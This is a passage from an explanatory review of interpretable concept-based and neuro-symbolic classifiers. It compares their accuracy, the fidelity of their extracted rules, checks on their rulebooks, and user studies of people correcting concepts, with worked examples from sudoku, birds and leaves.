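The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the shares are concentrated on the largest total. The network divides all the shares by the largest one and multiplies each concept's value by its rescaled share. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a multiple of the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is small when a few concepts hold most of the share.

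Suppose three concepts have totals of 3, 2 and 0.5, and $\tau = 1$. Their shares are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, which become multipliers of 1, 0.37 and 0.08. To extract a rule, the method keeps only concepts with a multiplier of at least 0.5 and rounds their values to true or false. It then records which combinations the network accepts and joins the conditions in each combination with "and". Finally, it joins the most common combinations with "or" as long as this improves accuracy on held-out data.

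In this example, only the first concept can appear in the rule, but the second still reaches the network at 37% strength and can change the label. So it is important to check how often the rule and the network agree, which Barbiero and colleagues call fidelity.

| Task | Entropy-based network | Short decision tree | Random forest | Ordinary network | Fidelity of the extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
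| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 79.1% |

For digits and birds, the ordinary network is truly end-to-end, going straight from the image to the label. For the other two tasks, which start from tables of data, it is the same network with a standard first layer. The birds come from CUB, the photo collection Koh and colleagues also used, but this experiment has 312 attributes instead of 112 and a different image network, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs.

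On birds, the entropy-based network is 0.15 points less accurate than the end-to-end network, a gap smaller than either standard error (0.20 and 0.51). This is good evidence that predicting concepts first need not reduce accuracy much, even on a task without a short exact rule. It is weaker evidence for logic, because the first column gives the accuracy of the neural network, not of the rules extracted from it.

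The distinction matters most in intensive care, where the rules disagree with the network for one patient in five. The rules are therefore a poor guide to what the network would predict for a particular patient. The 99.9% fidelity on birds may overstate how closely the rules match the network. If the calculation treats each of the 200 species as a separate yes-or-no question, a rule that always answered "no" would agree with a good network about 99.5% of the time.

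### Letting a neural network choose the rule

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for every input. It represents each concept both as a truth value between 0 and 1 and as an embedding, a list of numbers with no individual meanings. Small neural networks use the embeddings to determine which concepts matter and whether each should be present or absent. These choices form the rule, which the model then applies to the truth values.

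The final step uses fuzzy logic. If $r_i$ is the relevance of concept $i$, and $\ell_i$ is how well its truth value fits the rule, the score for the label is

$$\hat{y} = \min_i \max(1-r_i,\ \ell_i).$$

For a banana, the rule might require "yellow" and "not round" and ignore "soft". If "yellow" has a truth value of 0.8 and "round" has 0.1, then "not round" has 0.9. An ignored concept counts as 1, so the score is the minimum of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which is 0.8.

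The Deep Concept Reasoner reached 97.4% accuracy at adding two handwritten digits without being given the rules of addition or any digit labels. Four systems that had the rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. But the rules the Reasoner learned are closer to a table of sums than to arithmetic. For example, one rule is that the answer is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8. This comparison also doesn't include an end-to-end network.

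The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, introduced, restricts the choice to a fixed rulebook. It learns a limited number of rules during training, and people can read all of them. For each input, a neural selector gives every rule a probability. The probability of the label is then

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(\text{rule } s \text{ holds} \mid x).$$

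Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has two rules, "red and round" and "round but not red". An object is red with probability 0.8 and round with probability 0.9, so the rules hold with probabilities 0.72 and 0.18. If the selector gives the first rule a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the probability of "apple" is 0.67. If it gives each rule 0.5, the probability falls to 0.45 and the label changes, even though the probabilities of red and round are the same.

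An ordinary probabilistic logic classifier with these two rules would have no selector, and would predict "apple" whenever either rule held, which has probability 0.90.

Debot and colleagues prove that their model can match any neural network with a yes-or-no output, regardless of which concepts the model uses. The proof needs only three rules: one always returns yes, one returns yes only if every concept is present, and one returns yes only if every concept is absent. The selector picks the first rule to output yes. To output no, it picks the second rule if any concept is missing and the third if all are present.

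This guarantees that the model can reach high accuracy, but with those three rules the selector makes the whole decision and the concepts don't affect it. Debot and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore train the model to prefer rules that resemble the concepts present in the input. That preference applies only when the answer is "yes", so the rule selected for a "no" can still have little to do with what is in the picture.

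| System | Type of logic | What determines the label | Does a neural network choose the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFNSL | Plain | The same learned rules for every input | No |
| DPNL on leaves | Probabilistic | A supplied decision tree | No |
| Entropy-based network | Plain | A neural network, which the rules approximate | No |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Fuzzy | A rule written for each input | Yes |
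| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Probabilistic | Rules selected from a fixed rulebook | Yes |

### The cost of an incomplete list

A neural selector is attractive because no fixed rule can make up for a missing concept. For example, a classifier might have to sort 100 leaves, half from species A and half from species B, using only the margin and shape of each leaf.

| Margin | Shape | Species A | Species B | Most that any rule can get right |
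|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothed | Oval | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Toothed | Round | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Smooth | Oval | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Smooth | Round | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The rules can't distinguish leaves in the same row, so their best possible accuracy is 80%, from predicting the more common species in each row. If an end-to-end network gets 95% by also using the veins, and a set of short rules gets 78%, then 15 points of the 17-point gap come from the missing vein concept. Only two come from the short rules being less accurate than the best possible rules.

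Adding "glossy" to the list could raise the limit, and a person could still check every condition. If 2 of the 40 toothed, oval leaves from species A were glossy and 9 of the 10 from species B were, the rules could get 47 of those 50 right instead of 40, and the limit would rise to 87%.

The alternative is to add an unnamed feature and let training determine its meaning. This might raise accuracy to 95%, with a rule such as "species A if the margin is toothed, the shape is oval and feature 7 is on". But the classification of all 50 toothed, oval leaves then depends on feature 7, which a botanist can't check. Nothing limits the feature to the difficult cases, either. If it simply records the network's own prediction of the species, the best rule is "species A if feature 7 is on", which ignores margin and shape.

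Embeddings and neural selectors carry the same information, but it is harder to spot there. The selector could use the veins to choose between "species A if toothed and oval" and "species A if smooth and oval". For a toothed, oval leaf, the first rule gives A and the second doesn't. Each rule mentions only named concepts, and the model does apply the rule it displays, but the explanation doesn't show why the model chose that rule. One could measure the problem by keeping the concepts fixed, swapping in other rules from the rulebook, and counting how often the label changes.

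The Deep Concept Reasoner's results fit this account. It beat readable models by up to about 25 percentage points of AuROC, and Barbiero and colleagues report that its advantage was largest when the embeddings contained more information than the truth values. One such task was designed that way. On another, which used photographs of celebrities, the readable models did little better than chance. The test attributes in that task differed from the training attributes but correlated with them, as moustaches do with beards. This shows that the embeddings are useful, but that much of the useful information was in the part people can't read.

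### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. The argument is mainly about structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age). Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

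Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. Readable models also make mistakes in the data easier to notice, and correcting them can improve accuracy.

The opposing view rests on images and language, where most of the best results come from neural networks. Barbiero and colleagues open their 2021 paper with this point, and treat the gap between readable models and black boxes as a problem for research to solve. By 2023, they recommended simple readable models for easy tasks, black boxes where nobody needs an explanation, and the Deep Concept Reasoner where people need an explanation and simpler models fail.

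Their 2021 results support Rudin on some tasks but not on others. In intensive care, a short decision tree was about as accurate as the neural network (77.5% against 77.8%). When outcomes are this unpredictable, a complex model can add little accuracy. But on electoral democracy, which is also structured data, the tree was nine points less accurate than the network. Bayesian Rule Lists, a readable method that Rudin helped develop, reached 91.2%, which closed most of the gap.

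The tree scored lower partly because Barbiero and colleagues limited its height to keep its rules about as long as those from the other methods. On birds, the short tree scored 81.6%, while a random forest using the same kind of concepts scored 91.9% and the end-to-end network 93.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from the height limit and little from using concepts, although concept leakage may have helped the forest.

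The bird results are also relevant to Rudin's claim about many equally good models. When Barbiero and colleagues trained the entropy-based network on five different splits of the data, its accuracy barely changed, but the concepts in its rules overlapped by only about 36%. We would expect this if many different sets of rules worked almost equally well. Having many such sets would make it easier to find a readable model, but harder to claim that any one set is the reason a bird belongs to its species.

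Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the input. Rudin's claim about structured data assumes that someone has already found meaningful columns, whereas an image classifier has to produce them from pixels. The Deep Concept Reasoner's 25-point advantage comes from tasks where the columns were inadequate, so it doesn't contradict Rudin's claim about tasks where they are good.

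Producing good columns can be expensive. CUB has 312 attributes and 11,788 photographs, which makes about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels if every photograph gets its own. The end-to-end network needed only the 11,788 species labels. If both approaches had the same annotation budget, the end-to-end network could train on many more photographs, and its lead might then be larger than 0.15 points.

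## What can people do with readable rules?

People can check readable rules before anyone relies on them, trace a label back to particular concepts, correct a concept and recompute the label, and edit the rules. In controlled studies, letting people see and correct a model's concepts had small benefits that depended on the task, and about a third or more of the people who could correct concepts never did.

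### Checking rules before deployment

FFNSL learned from rotated digits that a sudoku grid is invalid if two cells in the same column are in different blocks. Anyone who knows sudoku would reject this rule without running any test grids.

Larger rule sets need a program to check them. Debot and colleagues designed the Concept-based Memory Reasoner with this in mind. Nobody can tell from the rulebook which rule the neural selector will pick for a given input, so the check has to cover every possible choice. Take the earlier "apple" rulebook, with the rules "red and round" and "round but not red", and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ stand for the selector picking each one. Exactly one of them is true, and the label follows from

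$$\text{apple} \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \wedge \text{red} \wedge \text{round}) \vee (s_2 \wedge \text{round} \wedge \neg \text{red}).$$

Someone then states a property, and a program searches for a case that fits the formula but breaks the property. There are only eight cases here, and none of them is an apple that isn't round, so "every apple is round" holds whichever rule the selector picks. "Everything red and round is an apple" fails, because the selector might pick the second rule for a red, round object.

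Debot and colleagues report verifying that their model for celebrity photographs never gives a bald person wavy hair. The guarantee can fail in two ways. First, one of the three rules for wavy hair requires all twelve concepts, including baldness and blond hair. The researchers count that rule as always false because nobody is both bald and blond, but the network predicts the two concepts separately and could predict both. Second, the check covers only predicted concepts, so if the network fails to detect that someone is bald, the model can still label the hair wavy.

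In the rulebook for restaurant reviews, one rule for "negative" has no conditions, so the selector can use it to label any review negative. Other rules require the food to be both good and bad, so the selector can use them to avoid labeling a review negative. Because the selector can choose either kind of rule, no useful link between the concepts and the label can pass the check. Sudoku classifiers with fixed rules and no selector don't have this problem.

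### Tracing a wrong label to one cell

Suppose the digit network reads this valid grid correctly except for the 4 in row 3, column 3, which it reads as a 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 (read as 1) | 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rules now find two 1s in row 3, two in column 3 and two in the lower right block, so they label the grid "invalid". All three pairs include the cell in row 3, column 3. A person can look at that cell's image, see a 4 and correct the label, and the rules then return "valid". If the program reported only the first pair it found, the person would have to look at two images, still far fewer than all 16.

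The three pairs don't prove that the network made a mistake, since a grid with a real 1 in that cell would produce the same explanation.

The explanation also doesn't show why the network misread the 4. The image might be smudged, or the network might read every 4 with an open top as a 1. A record of corrections could reveal such a pattern, but finding its cause would require studying the digit network.

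Tracing is much less effective when the classifier wrongly labels a grid valid. If the network misreads one of two matching digits and so misses the grid's only repeat, the explanation is only that no two cells clash. This doesn't identify the misread cell, so a person would have to check every cell.

When a classifier uses the full probabilities, there may also be no pair of matching cells to explain an "invalid" label. Suppose the network gives the misread cell a probability of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.38 for the correct digit, 4, and gives the correct digit 0.99 in every other cell. On the 4×4 grid, the probability of "valid" is about 0.33, and correcting the cell raises it to 0.86. On a valid 9×9 grid, the same correction raises it only from 0.17 to 0.45, so the label stays "invalid" even though no two cells appear to match. To raise the probability above 0.5, the person would have to confirm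 12 more digits, all of which the network had already read correctly.

### Correcting concepts

Simple arithmetic shows how much corrections could help on 9×9 grids. A-NeSI's 62% accuracy implies, as calculated earlier, that its network reads about 98.3% of cells correctly. Suppose errors are independent, half of the grids are valid, and a person finds and fixes up to a set number of misread cells in each valid grid without changing any real repeats.

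| Corrections allowed per grid | Estimated accuracy on grids |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

These estimates assume a perfect helper, but they show why sudoku suits this use well. Most grids contain only a few errors, and the rules show where to look.

Experiments often simulate human correction by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Debot and colleagues did this for every concept in the task of adding two handwritten digits.

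| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model with a neural label half | 97.4% | 100% |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 97.3% | 100% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7% | 94.1% |

The model in the top row has no readable rules, yet it benefits as much from corrected concepts as the Memory Reasoner does. So correcting concepts requires named concepts but not logic. The bottom two models also use embeddings, which presumably still carried information from the misread images after the correction.

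Corrections help much less when nobody knows which concept to fix. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues combine pairs of concepts with soft versions of logical operations such as "and" and "either but not both". They took bird photographs that each model had misclassified and replaced the predicted values of four, eight or ten randomly chosen concepts with the true ones. This fixed more of their model's errors than of the alternatives', but even ten corrections fixed at most about one error in seven. Many of the chosen concepts were probably correct already.

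Choosing the most misleading concept to correct works better. One correction to a combined pair raised their model's confidence in the right species by an average of 0.52, compared with 0.21 for a standard bottleneck model after two corrections to single concepts. However, the average seems to include only images that the correction fixed. The correction also relies on true concept values, whereas a person looking at an unfamiliar bird would first have to find the error.

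### Editing and reusing rules

A popular variant of sudoku also forbids repeats on the two long diagonals. To adapt a rule-based classifier, a programmer lists the cells on each diagonal and adds one rule:

`invalid :- diag(A, D), diag(B, D), value(A, N), value(B, N), neq(A, B).`

The digit network needs no new training. In the valid grid above, the diagonal from the top left reads 1, 4, 4, 1, so the new rule makes that grid invalid. An end-to-end network would need new labelled grids to learn the variant.

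Debot and colleagues tested whether people could also improve rules that a model was still learning. They limited the Memory Reasoner to too few rules to cover every pair of digits with a given sum separately, so it learned rules that combined several pairs. One rule for the sum 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After the researchers added a separate rule for 1 + 2 and continued training, the old rule narrowed to 3 + 0. This happened in every run, but the researchers knew all the correct rules in advance and only had to supply the missing ones.

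Another proposed use is editing rules to remove bias, for example by making a concept irrelevant in a rule. That stops the rule from using the concept, but the selector may still receive the whole input. If a company removed "young" from every hiring rule, the selector could still pick stricter rules for applicants who look older. Using fixed rules without a selector prevents this, though other concepts could still stand in for age.

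### Do people make better decisions?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, see the model's label, see the label with six concepts, or see the concepts and be able to change them.

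| Task | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. On sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while people who saw only the label did not. However, the difference between the concept and label-only groups was not significant. The best groups were only about three points more accurate than the model alone.

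Some results were more encouraging. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. On sparrows, people who changed concepts were right 86% of the time overall, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). That comparison excludes the 35% who never changed anything, and the remaining people may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

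People changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. On sparrows, they changed 5% of the correct concepts but only 33% of the wrong ones. On emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgment, they changed 9% of the correct concepts and 22% of the wrong ones, and the changes didn't improve accuracy.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images of skin conditions, using a model that was right about seven of them. All 12 could change the model's concepts, and seven did. Those seven had an accuracy of 78.6%, against 78.0% for the other five, which is no meaningful difference. The study had no group without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped the participants.

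In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Players made better choices when the advice came with concepts, such as the total value of their cards, than when it was shown alone (one-sided p = 0.042). This result would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Changing concepts brought no significant gain.

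The doctors' changes made the concepts more accurate in most cases, but the model's diagnosis generally didn't improve. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The blackjack players often moved a concept back and forth to see what would happen. A readable rule might save people this trial and error by showing which concepts would change the label. Neither study tested this, because participants saw the concepts but not the rules or weights that combined them.

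Evidence on whether concepts help people predict a model's output is also mixed. Bogani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which concepts helped, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which concept-based explanations did poorly at helping people predict a model's answers or find its biases.

### Misplaced trust

Understanding a model better should help people know when to reject its advice. In the dermatology study, doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82% of the time when they changed no concepts and 66% of the time when they did. The model was right 70% of the time, so Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

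Blackjack players, by contrast, agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (87% of cases) than when they didn't (77%). Part of this increase arises because the study counted a match with the model's advice either before or after a change as agreement. The extra agreement didn't produce significantly better play, and Furby and colleagues interpret it as a sign that some players trusted the model too much.

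In the larger studies by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust ratings didn't differ between the kinds of help. However, people who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the model would beat a human novice. Their doubt could be a reasonable response to seeing the model's mistakes, or it could lead them to ignore good advice.

### What readable rules cost

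Concept labels often take the most work to collect. Bogani and colleagues used 6,384 concept labels to train a six-concept model for emails and 28,470 to train one for birds. The part of the bird model that turns concepts into a species needed only 51 labelled birds. The dermatology model used 22 concepts and 2,574 training images, or about 57,000 yes-or-no labels. Its dataset originally had 48 concepts, but Furby and colleagues dropped those that appeared in fewer than 50 images. A rare sign can matter a great deal in a diagnosis, but a concept-based model can't use it without enough labelled examples.

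Labels that take less work to collect are less reliable. The bird dataset labels whole species, so a bird photographed from behind may be labelled as having a visible striped breast. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by choosing test images in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand. People would face more confusing cases in ordinary use than in this test.

Someone also has to write and maintain the background knowledge. For sudoku, a short program can list the row, column and block of every cell. Most subjects lack such a regular layout. Changing a rule may take a minute, but adding a concept means labelling old examples again. If fraudsters started putting QR codes in their emails, a developer would need to label about 1,000 emails for that concept to match the data behind the existing six concepts.

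Rules can also become too long to read. In the Memory Reasoner's rulebook for birds, the rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 attributes to be present and the other 93 to be absent. Another of its rules, for black hair, has 30 conditions, including blond hair, a goatee, heavy makeup and a hat. It probably gives the selector a rule to pick when the answer is "no". Anyone who read it as a description of black hair would be misled. By comparison, Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, and the larger studies showed people only six.

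### Explaining a network after training

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. This needs no concept labels when the input is already a table of meaningful numbers. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained networks on two medical tables, one for breast cancer and one for diabetes. They then fitted a decision tree to imitate each network, turned each path through the tree into a rule, and removed rules that contributed little.

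| Task | Network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Four rules are easy to read, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that they match the network. Alsowail and colleagues warn that the tree is only an approximation, but they don't report its fidelity to the network. On diabetes, the network is wrong in 23% of cases and the selected rules in 27%, so the two could agree in anywhere from 50% of cases, if they never make the same mistake, to 96%, if the rules repeat all of the network's mistakes.

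Removing rules to improve accuracy can make a rule set match the network less closely. A rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers the rule set's accuracy, but it belongs in a faithful account of the network. Even if the rules and the network agree on every test case, they could reach their answers in different ways.

The digit network has no rules to read, so an after-the-fact method is still the natural tool for the misread 4. A saliency map could highlight the strokes that influenced the reading. But in the dermatology study, accuracy was 82% for the six people who had saliency maps and 75% for the six who didn't. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), though a study that small could easily miss a real benefit.

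Alsowail and colleagues use the selected rules as the classifier instead of the original network, which avoids the question of fidelity. The rules account exactly for every label, but accuracy falls by two percentage points on breast cancer and four on diabetes.
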